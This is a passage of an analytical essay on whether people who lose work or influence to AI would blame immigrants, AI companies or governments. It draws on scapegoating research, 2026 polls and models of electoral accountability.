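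Kaihovaara and Im also found that attitudes to migration are far more strongly linked to automation risk than to offshoring risk, according to a summary in the Institute for the Future of Work's *Jobs at risk*.

### People who do worry about machines

Wu and Buzzelli describe workers who worry about foreigners instead of machines. Other people worry about both. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2020), in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, combined 12 studies with 31,581 participants in all. Seven of the studies used American and European data from 1986 to 2017. People who thought automation did more harm to workers also tended to view immigrants more negatively.

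The link remained after Gamez-Djokic and Waytz adjusted for political ideology and for worry about other threats to jobs, such as inflation and offshoring. They attribute it to two kinds of threat. Automation may make immigrants seem like rivals for scarce jobs and money, and may make people feel that their group's values and position are under attack.

This mechanism differs from misattribution because these people had identified automation as a problem. They could know exactly what a machine had done and still want fewer immigrants competing for the remaining jobs, which would be closer to substitution.

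In the last of the 12 studies, participants had to decide which workers a company should lay off to cut costs. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* reports that participants who read that the company was automating tasks chose to lay off a larger percentage of the immigrants than those who read that it was restructuring. This is discrimination but not necessarily blame, since nobody had suggested that immigrants had caused the layoffs.

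Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They proposed that robots make differences between people, such as religion, look small next to their shared humanity. In one of their six studies, 323 people read either that robots were taking over human jobs or that the robot workforce was largely a myth. Those who read that robots were taking jobs reported slightly less anxiety about immigrants and people of other races, religions and sexual orientations. In another study, making robots more salient led to more equal wages across groups in an economic simulation.

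The effects were small, and the study with the two articles had no neutral group for comparison. In a survey, Jackson and colleagues also found that people who were more anxious about robots were less prejudiced. For some of that analysis, they subtracted each person's average response from that person's answers. This removes the effect of a general tendency to be anxious, but it can create negative correlations by itself. The experiments don't have that problem, so they are better evidence.

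Both sets of results may be right. Jackson and colleagues suggest that automation reduces prejudice only when people know robots are taking their jobs, and that people who don't know may blame immigrants and foreigners. Consistent with this, their data from 37 countries show that explicit prejudice increased more in countries that had automated faster over 42 years, partly because unemployment had risen. How people picture the technology may also matter. A humanoid robot in a factory looks like a member of another group, but a self-service checkout does not, and software that screens job applications is more like the checkout.

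### Robots and votes for the radical right

The evidence on voting is less directly about blame. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They wanted to avoid a problem with studies that, like Wu's, use people's current jobs. A man whose factory installed robots may now drive a delivery van, and a study that looked only at his current job would miss the robots' effect on him.

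Researchers estimated which occupations each person would probably have worked in before robots spread. To measure each person's exposure to robots, they combined this estimate with how easily machines could do that work and how quickly the person's country was adopting robots. People with more exposure were more likely to support the radical right, whose parties combine nationalism with hostility to immigration. The link remained when the researchers controlled for hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism and exposure to globalization.

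This is better evidence than Wu's survey that automation affects politics, but weaker evidence about blame. A vote for one of these parties may express anger at immigrants, at the established parties or at both. The same ambiguity affects the claim by Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) that automation helped Donald Trump win the American presidency in 2016. Trump campaigned against imports and immigration, but he also ran against the party that held the presidency. Angry votes for him fit both the scapegoating view and the view that voters punish incumbents.

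A party's share of the vote can also rise without new supporters if other people stop voting. Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023) found that turnout in US federal elections from 2000 to 2016 fell in counties with more exposure to industrial robots. Greater exposure to imports did not reduce turnout, even though the two shocks had similar effects on income. Their survey experiment suggests that the difference comes from how effective people think government intervention would be.

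Suppose 600 people vote in a town and 120 of them choose a radical-right party, giving it 20 per cent of the vote. If 100 supporters of other parties then stay at home because they think no government can help, the same 120 votes make 24 per cent, even though nobody has started to blame immigrants. It is not clear that this happened in Europe, but the example shows why researchers need to know what voters think caused their losses, as well as how they voted.

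### Cotton prices and lynchings

The idea that hardship turns people against minorities is much older than research on robots. Psychologists in the 1930s and 1940s argued that frustration produces aggression, and that people who cannot attack the source of their frustration attack someone else. The most famous evidence came from Hovland and Sears (1940), who compared the number of lynchings in the American South between 1882 and 1930 with the value of cotton, on which much of the region's economy depended. Mobs killed more people in years when cotton did badly. Most of the victims were black, and they had not caused the fall in prices.

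This pattern may not be a reliable guide to whether economic losses from AI would lead to similar violence. Lynchings became less common over these decades as the economy grew, and two series that move in opposite directions over time can look related even if neither affects the other. Hovland and Sears tried to remove the long-term trends, and later researchers debated their method.

In *From Lynching to Gay Bashing*, Green, Glaser and Rich (1998) re-examined the figures on cotton prices and lynchings. The link was fragile and disappeared when they extended the series beyond 1930. Cotton prices collapsed in the Great Depression, but lynchings did not surge as the theory predicts. They also compared hate crimes and unemployment in New York City between 1987 and 1995 and found no relationship.

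The reanalysis removes the best-known historical support for the idea that economic frustration leads automatically to attacks on minorities. Hard times might still increase prejudice without increasing violence, which is an extreme response. Green and colleagues suggested that frustration may fade quickly, or that it has little effect unless prominent politicians blame a minority for people's troubles. Achen and Bartels made a similar argument about the influenza of 1918.

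### Losing control and finding an enemy

Psychologists have since studied the loss of control itself, which resembles gradual disempowerment more than a fall in cotton prices does. In *An Existential Function of Enemyship* (2010), Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild argued that having a powerful enemy can be reassuring, because people can watch, avoid or fight an enemy but can't do much about dangers that strike at random.

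The researchers tested this in four studies. In one, they threatened people's sense of control over the dangers around them, and the participants believed more strongly that a political enemy had the power to conspire. In another, people were especially likely to believe an enemy had influence over events when society seemed disordered. In the last, people whose sense of control was under threat saw less risk in the world, and felt more in control, after thinking about an enemy whose power was unclear.

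Rothschild and colleagues (2012) separated two reasons for scapegoating. They told one group of participants that people like them had caused environmental damage, and told another that the cause was unknown. Both messages increased scapegoating, the first by making people feel guilty and the second by reducing their sense of control. The second result is more relevant here. If AI slowly reduces people's influence and nobody can say why, those people will be in much the same position as the second group.

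But these findings do not imply that people would blame foreigners. *Culturally Grounded Scapegoating in Response to Illness and the COVID-19 Pandemic* applies the same theory to patients and their relatives. It proposes that a lack of control contributes to violence against doctors and nurses in China and to distrust of the healthcare system in the United States. A person who needs someone to blame could choose an immigrant, a government minister or the head of an AI company.

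The experiments also measured what people believed shortly after a threat to their sense of control, so they can't show how people would respond to gradual disempowerment, which could last for decades. Over that time people might get used to having less say, or they might go on looking for enemies.

### Which group people would choose

*Exploring the Motivation Behind Discrimination and Stigmatization Related to COVID-19* reviews theories of how people choose scapegoats. Critics of the frustration theory pointed out that it could not explain why people pick on one unpopular group and leave another alone. The psychologist Peter Glick tried to fill this gap with what he called an ideological theory. According to the review, scapegoats are mostly weak and excluded minorities who look different and cannot easily defend themselves.

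Glick's work on antisemitism also bears on who would be blamed for AI. People blame a group for a disaster only if they believe it had the power and the intention to cause one. German Jews were a small minority who could not protect themselves, but the Nazis portrayed them as secretly controlling finance and the press. Glick argued that people adopt such an ideology because it seems to explain their troubles and offers a solution.

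Poor migrants would then be unlikely scapegoats for a loss of control to AI, since few people could believe that a fruit picker runs the software that rejects their loan applications. They could still be blamed for low wages. Foreigners with technical skill or money, such as immigrant engineers or a rival country's AI companies, would be more believable scapegoats for the loss of control. *The double-edged sword of scapegoration*, a 2026 article on hostility to immigrants, adds that the target has to be socially available and politically sanctioned.

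Some American politicians already attribute job losses to the hiring of skilled foreign workers. The H-1B visa lets employers in the United States hire foreign graduates for specialised jobs, many of them in computing. In September 2025 President Trump signed a proclamation imposing a $100,000 payment on new applications. In it, he accused employers of using the programme to replace Americans with cheaper foreign workers, and cited technology companies that had obtained visas while laying off thousands of people.

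Some of that criticism may be fair, since a company can use visas to hold down pay. But writing software is also one of the things AI does best, so the effects of visas, offshoring and AI can be as hard to separate as those of offshoring and AI were for the former Amazon worker. A programmer in her position could blame any of the three and be at least partly right.

The proclamation shows that a politician can direct anger about lost computing jobs at foreigners while AI is spreading through the same work, but not that people who fear AI share that anger. Wu, Buzzelli and Mutz gathered their data before the current wave of AI, and none of them asked about skilled-worker visas.

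## The view that people would blame AI and its makers

Most of the research predicting that people would blame foreigners comes from a time when few people thought much about automation. By 2026 Americans had firm opinions about AI, most of them unfavourable. People who already recognise AI's role may not look for anyone else to blame. On this view, they would direct their anger about lost work and lost influence at AI itself and at the companies that build and install it.

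Wu argued that automation escaped blame because it was hard to see, people liked technology, and politicians gained more from attacking foreigners. All three conditions have weakened. About half of American employees use AI at work, according to SAN's *Half of Americans are using AI at work*, so many of them deal directly with a technology that might replace them. Ravi Mangla, a spokesperson for the left-wing Working Families Party, complained to The New Republic that the heads of AI companies "say outright that this will cause massive job loss". Employers now give AI as their leading reason for cutting jobs, according to a layoff-tracking firm quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation.

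The public's liking for technology does not extend to AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, to 52 per cent the following summer, and has barely changed since. Expectations about work have continued to worsen. In the questionnaire that Pew Research Center (2026) released with these results, 71 per cent of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024, and 5 per cent expected more jobs.

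Politicians have noticed that voters dislike AI, as the campaigns against data centres showed. But voters can dislike AI and still care more about the price of food. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, found in January 2026 that AI had grown more in importance to voters over the previous year than any other issue, though it still ranked only 29th out of 39.

### Threshing machines in 1830

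Workers have blamed machines before. English farm labourers used to spend the winter threshing (beating grain out of the straw), when farms had little other work for them. Threshing machines needed far fewer workers. In the late summer of 1830, labourers in Kent began to smash the machines, and the attacks spread across the south and east of England. Crowds also burned haystacks and demanded higher wages. Historians call these events the Swing riots, after "Captain Swing", the invented leader whose name appeared on threatening letters to farmers.

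Historians have offered other causes, including bad weather, the system of poor relief, and enclosure, which turned land that villagers had shared into private fields. The economists Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested how much the machines mattered. They used old newspaper advertisements for farms with threshing machines to identify which parishes had adopted the machines, then compared those parishes with records of unrest. Riots were roughly twice as common in parishes with an advertised machine as in parishes without one.

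That comparison could mislead if farmers bought machines mainly where they already got on badly with their labourers. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked at soil. Heavy soils suited wheat, and early threshing machines were most useful for wheat, so farmers on heavy soil had a reason to buy them however they got on with their labourers. Those parishes also had more unrest, which suggests that the machines were a cause of it. This inference depends on heavy soil having led to riots only through the machines. That assumption is reasonable but not certain, because wheat parishes may have differed in other ways, such as depending more on seasonal labour.

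The same machine caused more anger in some places than in others. Labourers rioted less where they could find other work, and more where enclosure had already made them poorer. So to riot, people had to recognise the cause of their loss and also be in circumstances that made the loss hurt.

Few losses from AI are as obvious as the loss of farm work to a threshing machine. The machine stood in a barn that the whole village passed, it did the job that particular men had done the winter before, and the villagers knew the farmer who owned it by name. But when a bank licenses software from a company in another city and then hires fewer clerks, the people who would have got those jobs have no obvious place to protest.

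### What Americans feared in 2026

In a Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters on 17–20 April 2026, 56 per cent said AI hurts job creation in the United States and 21 per cent said it helps. The survey also found that 54 per cent had an unfavourable opinion of AI and 43 per cent a favourable one.

Voters were much less worried about AI's effect on their own lives. Only 30 per cent thought it hurt them, 26 per cent thought it helped, and 43 per cent thought it made no difference. Another Fox News poll, which SAN reports, showed a similar gap. In that poll, 59 per cent of registered voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created over five years, but 69 per cent of those with jobs were unconcerned about losing their own in that time.

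Americans are more optimistic about AI's effect on economic growth than about its effect on jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes this gap as the most striking result of a new monthly index by Axios and the polling company CivicScience, which surveyed more than 7,300 adults online between 1 and 26 October. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 10 percentage points on whether AI would speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by about 30 points on whether it would create more jobs. People who hold both beliefs think AI will make the country richer but that the gains will go to somebody else, which is more likely to cause resentment than a simple fear of recession.

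How many people fear for their own work depends heavily on the question. The lowest figure comes from Economic Innovation Group's *The American Worker Project 2025 Topline* (2025), a survey for an American policy organisation, which let people choose between threat, opportunity and neither. Gallup asks workers each year whether they worry about various misfortunes, including technology making their job obsolete. dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* reports that this worry rose by seven points in a year, while worry about layoffs, shorter hours and lower pay hardly changed. The worry about technology was much more common among workers under 45 (34 per cent) than among older workers (19 per cent).

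CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll that asked about whole households. Graduates were about as likely to be worried as other people, but 61 per cent of Democrats were worried, compared with 47 per cent of Republicans. Working Families Power, an advocacy group allied with the Working Families Party, commissioned the poll with the highest figure and gave it to The New Republic. Its pollsters interviewed only working-class voters, defined by income, education, type of work, home ownership and savings, and interviewed extra people in closely contested districts.

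| Where reported | When | Who answered | What they feared | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Innovation Group | 13–20 August 2025 | 1,512 adults in work or looking for it | AI could harm their career or job satisfaction | 24 |
| dpa-AFX, on Gallup | 3–24 August 2026 | US workers | Technology could soon make their job obsolete | 27 |
| CNA, on Reuters/Ipsos | Six days ending 8 June 2026 | 4,531 adults | AI could put them or someone in their household out of work | 53 |
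| The New Republic, on Working Families Power | June 2026 | 2,511 working-class registered voters | AI could affect their job, household income or the jobs of people close to them | 62 |

The poll results differ partly because the pollsters interviewed different groups. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions' wording, because someone with a safe job may still worry about a spouse's or child's. Headlines saying that "half of Americans" fear for their jobs are therefore too strong, since only about a quarter of workers feared for their own.

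The trend in Gallup's figures is harder to dismiss, because Gallup has asked about the same worry since 2017, when 13 per cent of workers had it. Among graduates, the share rose from 8 per cent in 2021 to 25 per cent in 2026. Robots mostly threatened people in factories and warehouses, but AI now also worries people who write reports, sit on committees and know how to reach a journalist or a member of Congress. These people may be better able to make AI a political target.

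### From worry to blame

All of these figures measure worry about what AI might do, whereas blame concerns a loss that has already happened. Someone who has worried about AI for years can lose her job because her employer's biggest customer went bankrupt, and someone else can lose his to software he had never heard of.

In the first quarter of 2026, Gallup asked Americans who were out of work because of a layoff to describe in their own words the main reason their employer let them go. Only 1 per cent mentioned AI or automation, according to James and Pendell in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*. People more often mentioned restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their role.

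This result counts most against the view that people would blame AI. Almost nobody who had lost a job named AI as the main cause, even though half the country disliked it and the press was covering it heavily at the time. The question suited this purpose because it did not suggest any answers. If it had offered a list that included "AI", more people would probably have chosen it.

James and Pendell warn that the 1 per cent figure may understate AI's influence. A manager who buys software and then removes a layer of staff may call this a restructuring, and the staff may repeat the word because they have heard no other explanation. If so, the figure is evidence that people still fail to notice AI's influence even when they are alert to it. These people would blame the firm, the economy or themselves, much as Wu's account predicts for an earlier kind of machine.

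Some people suspect AI without being sure. CNA quotes Jennifer Schalhoub, a 62-year-old freelance writer in New Jersey who had recently lost work writing letters to officials on behalf of campaigns. She suspected that AI had a role in it, and said that AI was taking over "because people care less and less about the quality" of the work. Though she suspected the technology, her complaint was about the people who accepted what it produced.

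The survey also leaves out job seekers who were never hired, and they may matter more than the laid-off workers Gallup asked. No employer owes an explanation to a graduate who applies for 80 jobs and gets none.

### Machines compared with immigrants

None of the figures so far comes from a question that required people to choose among AI, employers, immigrants, trade and the government as the cause of lost jobs. Without such a question, a poll can show that most people blame AI even if they blame something else more.

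The closest survey is from 2017, long before ChatGPT. Gallup and Northeastern University asked 3,297 American adults by post whether new technology (including automation, robots and AI) or immigration and offshoring combined was the greater threat to jobs over the next decade. Fifty-eight per cent chose technology and 42 per cent chose immigration and offshoring. Republicans were split about evenly, while Democrats chose technology by two to one. Workers were more likely to worry about losing their own job to technology (23 per cent) than to an immigrant (12 per cent).

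This does not fit easily with the idea that people overlook automation. Only a year earlier, hardly anyone had mentioned technology when asked for the country's most important problem. Both results can be accurate, because people who never think of automation unprompted may still choose it when they see it on a questionnaire. In an election, candidates and the press prompt voters, and in 2016 they talked about Mexico and China.

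The Economic Innovation Group's August 2025 survey found the opposite order. Respondents separately rated several things as a threat to their own career or an opportunity for it.

| | A threat (%) | An opportunity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal immigrants | 40 | 21 |
| New technologies | 26 | 57 |
| Foreign goods and services | 22 | 41 |
| Legal immigrants | 18 | 40 |

Illegal immigrants come first by a wide margin, even though half of the respondents worked at a desk or in an office, where few people compete with them. This seems to support the scapegoating view, though other answers in the survey give some reasons for caution. Asked what politicians should put first to make workers' lives better, only 6 per cent chose reducing unauthorised immigration and 3 per cent chose higher tariffs. Most chose cheaper essentials or cheaper housing, but the list had no option for restraining AI.

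The phrase "new technologies" also sounds less threatening than "AI", since it covers a nurse's new scanner as well as a program that writes her notes. In the same survey, 42 per cent of respondents called AI a threat to American workers in general, and 28 per cent called it an opportunity. Both surveys were about future threats rather than past harms. They support the modest conclusion that large numbers of Americans find both technology and immigrants plausible culprits, and that which one ranks higher depends on how the question groups and names them.

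### Blaming AI for losses it did not cause

If people become used to blaming AI, they may also blame it for harm it did not cause. That would be the opposite kind of misattribution from the one Wu describes.

In June 2026 James Poulos, writing for Blaze Media, a conservative American outlet, called AI "the perfect scapegoat". He argues that ordinary Americans had lost the means of building a middle-class life before AI arrived, because of the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic lockdowns, high inflation, used-up savings and the rising cost of getting ahead. In his view, people feel they can fight the machines and their makers in a way they could not fight their own downward mobility. He argues that stopping AI would leave the real damage in place, and thinks the country may even need to rely on AI more heavily to repair it.

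His argument has the same structure as the argument about immigrants, with AI in their place. Strictly speaking, only people can be scapegoats, so an angry person who smashes a delivery robot is mistaken about the cause, but she is scapegoating only if she blames engineers or executives.

If Poulos is right, people who are doing badly should dislike AI more, whether or not it threatens their work. Some polling is consistent with this. Semafor reports that in a poll by Ipsos and Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal group, about four in ten workers earning $100,000 or more expected AI to make their jobs better, compared with 19 per cent of those earning under $50,000. Fox News found that 54 per cent of voters in households with incomes of at least $100,000 had a favourable opinion of AI, well above the national figure. But better-paid people tend to have jobs in which AI is a useful assistant,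 and white-collar workers use it more, so the income gap may reflect what AI does for different people rather than scapegoating.

The timing counts somewhat against Poulos's explanation. Concern about AI jumped between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when large numbers of people first tried chatbots. Inflation had already peaked by then. If hardship alone had caused the reaction, concern should have risen earlier, though Poulos could answer that resentful people need a target and that ChatGPT became one.

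Whether the public blames AI too much also depends on how much harm AI has done. In the autumn of 2026, AI did not appear to be causing mass unemployment in the United States. The unemployment rate was 4.1 per cent, and dpa-AFX describes AI's overall effect on employment as modest. Brown and Rothschild (2026) note in *Concern about finding a job is spiking* that new claims for unemployment benefit had stayed below 200,000 for a month, which had rarely happened since the 1960s. Yet in a Pew survey of 5,062 adults between 28 September and 4 October, half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. Forty-eight per cent were very concerned that people who want work cannot find it, the highest share since Pew began asking.

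These people were not necessarily wrong. Layoffs were rare, but hiring was weak, and workers estimated that they had only a 46 per cent chance of finding a new job within three months if they lost theirs. Low unemployment today also does not disprove a forecast for the next 20 years. Showing that the public blames AI too much would require comparing people's beliefs about past job losses with a reliable count of those losses.

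The best-known evidence on actual job losses concerns young workers. In research published in 2025, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to track monthly employment in occupations that differ in how much of the work AI can do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell behind employment in less exposed ones. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady. By August 2026, the gap for young workers in the most exposed jobs had reached 19 per cent, according to a paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*.

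The 19 per cent figure compares employment among young workers in exposed jobs with employment among their peers, so it does not mean that 19 per cent of those young workers lost their jobs. If both groups start at 100 and the peers rise to 105, a 19 per cent gap leaves the young workers at about 85, a fall of 15. The fall would be 19 if the peers stayed at 100. Firms can also produce the whole gap by hiring fewer beginners without dismissing anyone, and dpa-AFX reports signs of weaker hiring for junior posts in exposed occupations.

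AI may not be the only reason beginners have fared badly. Technology companies recruited heavily during the pandemic and then pulled back as borrowing became more expensive. Remote work is another possible cause, because many of the jobs that AI can do can also be done from home, and a firm whose staff rarely meet may prefer recruits who need little training. Gallup found that 25 per cent of laid-off workers had been fully remote, against 13 per cent of people in work. This result covers layoffs at all ages, so it does not explain why beginners have fared worse than others, but it does show that remote workers may be more exposed to job loss for reasons that have little to do with AI.

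In the same survey, laid-off workers were less likely to have used AI than people who still had jobs, and the difference remained after Gallup adjusted for age, education, industry and how long ago the layoff happened. Among technology workers, those who used AI less than once a month were three times as likely to have lost their jobs. Employers may have dismissed people who would not adapt, or people in declining roles may have had less use for AI. If employers did dismiss people for not adapting, AI played a part in layoffs that the workers attributed to other causes.

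Some evidence does suggest that many people already attribute past job losses to AI. Berkowitz cites a survey by Axios and the polling firm Generation Lab in which more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. This is compatible with the finding that only 1 per cent of laid-off workers named AI, because many people can know the same laid-off worker. Suppose that one young adult in 300 has lost a job to AI and that everyone knows 100 others, picked at random. The chance that none of the 100 has lost a job to AI is 299/300 to the power of 100, or about 72 per cent, so about 28 per cent of young adults would know at least one who has. Real friends are not picked at random, and some of the reports will be mistaken, but many people can still know someone affected by a rare loss.

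People could thus blame AI too little in some cases and too much in others. A person who lost her job may have accepted her manager's explanation that the company was restructuring, while friends who have read about AI are sure that AI was the real reason. A graduate who cannot find a first job may be partly right to blame AI, while a retired couple may blame it for a town's decline that began 30 years ago.

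### Software and the people who own it

"Blaming AI" can mean objecting to the technology itself or to how a company profits from it. A call-centre worker may want a ban because she thinks machines should not do her job at all, or she may accept the software but object to the company keeping the savings and want a share. Most pollsters cannot tell these views apart, because they ask for an opinion of "AI" and let respondents decide what the word covers. CBS News came closer to separating them by asking Americans why AI companies encourage people to use the technology. Answers ranged from making everyday tasks easier to replacing human workers altogether.

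The Working Families Power poll suggests that many working-class voters hold the second view. At least 80 per cent wanted the government to support retraining for people who lose jobs to AI, with a contribution from the corporations that replace them. Voters also wanted employers to give notice before replacing jobs and to share the benefits through higher pay or a shorter working week. Sixty per cent wanted a pause in building data centres, but voters were not asking to stop AI.

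The poll's most quoted result deserves less weight than the support it found for specific measures. According to The New Republic, 73 per cent agreed that AI should serve workers and should not simply enrich billionaires while other people fear for their jobs. Few people would disagree with that statement, which combines a claim about what AI should do with a complaint about billionaires and comes from a group that campaigns against concentrated wealth. The support for specific measures is also limited as evidence, because the poll's wording identified who was to blame before respondents were asked about remedies.

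People may also have been angry at owners before AI and extended that anger to the new technology. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), the survey in which so many had heard of a job lost to AI, also found that only 47 per cent of Americans under 35 had a positive or neutral view of capitalism, compared with 68 per cent for socialism. Axios quotes one interpretation, that young people want to shake up the status quo but have no detailed economic system in mind. Young people with that outlook might blame AI companies for much the same reasons they blame landlords and banks.

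People who see AI as the threat can still be angry at politicians. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, an AI company where he works. People who expected AI to harm jobs and working conditions in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more inclined to see the political system as "rigged". The link was strongest among people who valued their work for its purpose, companionship or status, and weaker among those who worked mainly for the money. The survey cannot show which view came first, since people who distrust the political system may also expect the worst of AI.

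## The view that blaming governments and companies is no mistake

Governments and companies decide how AI enters people's lives, so it can be reasonable to hold them responsible for its effects. A clerk who loses her job to software, for example, could have good reason to vote against the government even if she has never thought about the software. A moral argument for this view is that people chose to build, buy and permit the technology, and blame belongs with those who can still change course. A separate argument, about incentives, is that punishing bad results can improve government even when voters don't know what caused them.

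Either argument can hold without the other. A company may deserve blame even if blaming it changes nothing, and people may do some good by voting against a government that is not to blame.

### Who can answer for a machine

Nobody can vote out, fine or sue an AI system. If a bank's software wrongly turns down loans, only people can switch it off or compensate the customers. Those people work for the bank, the firm that sold the software or the regulator that allowed it.

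In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999), the political scientist James Fearon calls one person accountable to another if the first has an obligation to act on the second's behalf and the second can reward or punish her for how she does it. Politicians are accountable to voters in this sense, as are employees to their employers, chief executives to their boards, and boards to shareholders. Nobody in the company was accountable to the clerk, although she was accountable to it. The government is accountable to her, so it makes sense for her to vote on a grievance about her employer.

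People harmed by AI can also sue companies, and since 1 January 2026 a California law, Assembly Bill 316, has limited how those companies can defend themselves. The bill's text says that a defendant that developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) mentions that automated systems can make critical errors in self-driving vehicles, medical diagnosis and home security. In a letter supporting the bill, the University of San Diego (2025) argued that if companies could shift blame to machines they had designed to act autonomously, injured people would have no recourse. The law firm Baker Botts traces the reasoning to an insight it credits to IBM in 1979. If computers make decisions but cannot be accountable for them, accountability passes to whoever built, modified or deployed the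 computers.

The law removes one excuse but doesn't establish who is at fault. According to a summary in AGORA's *California AB 316*, defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and whether someone else shares the fault. LCW's *AB 316* (2025) notes that employers may be liable for discrimination, so an applicant rejected by biased software could sue the employer that used it. The clerk probably couldn't sue, since replacing an employee with software is usually lawful.

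The moral argument is also weaker than it may seem, because someone can have a responsibility to remedy a harm without being guilty of it. For example, it makes sense to ask a minister who took office last month for help, but that minister has done nothing to deserve blame. Many people also share the power to change course, including customers who choose the cheaper service, and the argument gives no rule for dividing the blame among them.

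### Voting by results alone

Voters can give a government an incentive to work hard without deciding who was at fault. *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) models a voter who cannot observe what a politician does or separate its effects from those of outside events. She knows only how well off she is at the end of the term, which depends on the politician's effort multiplied by how favourable conditions were. The politician sees the conditions before deciding how hard to work. He would rather work less, but he wants to keep his job. The voter therefore sets a standard and re-elects him only if her welfare reaches it.

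Suppose conditions are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and keeping office is worth 0.8 units of effort to the politician. The voter sets her standard at 0.4. If conditions are 0.8, he can reach it with 0.5 units of effort, because 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If conditions are 0.5, he needs 0.8 units, the most he is willing to give. If they are 0.4, he would need a full unit, so he makes no effort and loses the election.

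A wave of job losses from AI would count as a fall in conditions. The politician who faces conditions of 0.4 loses office because of something he did not cause, and the voter may suspect this. She keeps to her standard anyway, because it makes him work whenever conditions are 0.5 or better.

The voter does worse if she sets the standard too high. If the value of office stays the same, the politician meets a standard of 0.4 half the time, which gives her 0.20 on average. He would meet a standard of 0.6 only a quarter of the time, giving her 0.15. A standard of 0.2 would also give her 0.15, because he would meet it three-quarters of the time but do less for her. Similarly, if voters insisted that pay keep rising whatever AI did, governments could give up trying to meet that standard.

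*Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Gieczewski and Li, 2023), a comment on the original article, corrects a flaw in Ferejohn's solution to his model. Voters do better to start strict and become more lenient, which gets more effort out of the politician early on. Ferejohn had concluded that they should keep the same standard at every election. Using a related model, *Political accountability under moral hazard* (Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos, 2025) finds that under the best rule for voters, first-term politicians are among the most likely to lose office and work the hardest.

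Ferejohn also found that voters lose control if each considers only their own benefits. Suppose three voters each demand 10 units and the politician needs two of their votes. He gives two voters what they ask for and the third nothing. The third would do better to ask for 9, so one of the others must then ask for 8, and the demands fall until nobody gets anything. Voters can avoid this by agreeing to judge the government on how the whole country is doing. That may be hard with AI, because it is likely to harm workers in some occupations long before others. A government could let call-centre workers lose their jobs and still win with the votes of people AI had made richer.

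### What a bad result reveals about a government

Ferejohn assumed that all politicians have the same abilities and motives. Under this assumption, a voter loses nothing by dismissing an unlucky politician, because his successor will be just like him. Real politicians differ, and Fearon argued that elections are better understood as a way to choose good politicians than as a way to punish poor performance. The past term is over by election day, so a sensible voter wants whoever will govern better in the next one. A bad result then matters to her as evidence of how well the incumbent would govern.

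*Learning about Voter Rationality* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2018) shows how voters can learn about a politician from an event the politician did not cause, such as a hurricane. Voters cannot tell whether an official has maintained the drains and prepared the emergency services until a storm comes. Suppose 60 of every 100 incumbents are well prepared, and voters start out thinking each incumbent is better than the challenger. Without a storm, voters re-elect all 100. With one, they re-elect only the 60 who prepared. A researcher would find that incumbents get fewer votes after hurricanes, even though no voter blamed them for the weather.

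The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a government is competent with probability 0.5, and so is the opposition. AI then puts many people out of work. A competent government might have a benefits system that can cope, so a bad outcome follows with probability 0.2. Under an incompetent government, the probability is 0.6. A voter who sees a bad outcome can work out how likely it is that her government is competent:

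(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25

The opposition is still competent with probability 0.5, so it is reasonable to replace the government, although it did not cause the shock.

If the shock is instead so severe that a bad outcome has probability 0.9 under either government, the calculation becomes 0.45 ÷ 0.90, which is 0.5. The voter has learned nothing and has no reason to prefer the opposition.

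In a hypothetical example, 100 countries face the same shock, and half of them have competent governments. Voters replace every government that has a bad outcome, and half of the replacements are competent. The table also includes an intermediate case, where competence helps a little.

| Chance of a bad outcome under a competent / incompetent government | Probability of competence after a bad outcome | Governments replaced | Competent governments replaced | Competent governments after the election |
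|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.25 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.47 | 85 | 40 | 52.5 |
| 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.50 | 90 | 45 | 50 |

In the first case, punishing bad outcomes raises the number of competent governments from 50 to 60. In the last, voters remove 90 governments and gain nothing. The defence of blaming governments therefore weakens as governments lose the power to affect outcomes. Ashworth and colleagues say that a shock "amplifies" the effect of a politician's quality when competence matters more than usual, as in the hurricane, and "mutes" it when competence matters less, as in a disaster that stops investment whoever is in office.

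While a government can still tax AI companies, retrain workers or decide which decisions must involve a human, people can learn a good deal about it from how well it does these things. If gradual disempowerment has gone so far that no government can do much, a bad outcome no longer helps people tell a good government from a bad one. The case for punishing governments would then be weakest when people had lost the most control.

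### What the voter still has to know

In Ashworth and colleagues' model, the voter does not know how good the politician is, but she can see how severe the shock was. This second assumption is hard to meet in the case of AI. Someone who sees only that jobs are disappearing may think she is in the first row of the table when she is in the last. She would then conclude that her government was probably incompetent, though the outcome gave her no evidence of that. So a voter needs some idea of whether a better government would have prevented her losses, even if she does not know everything that caused them.

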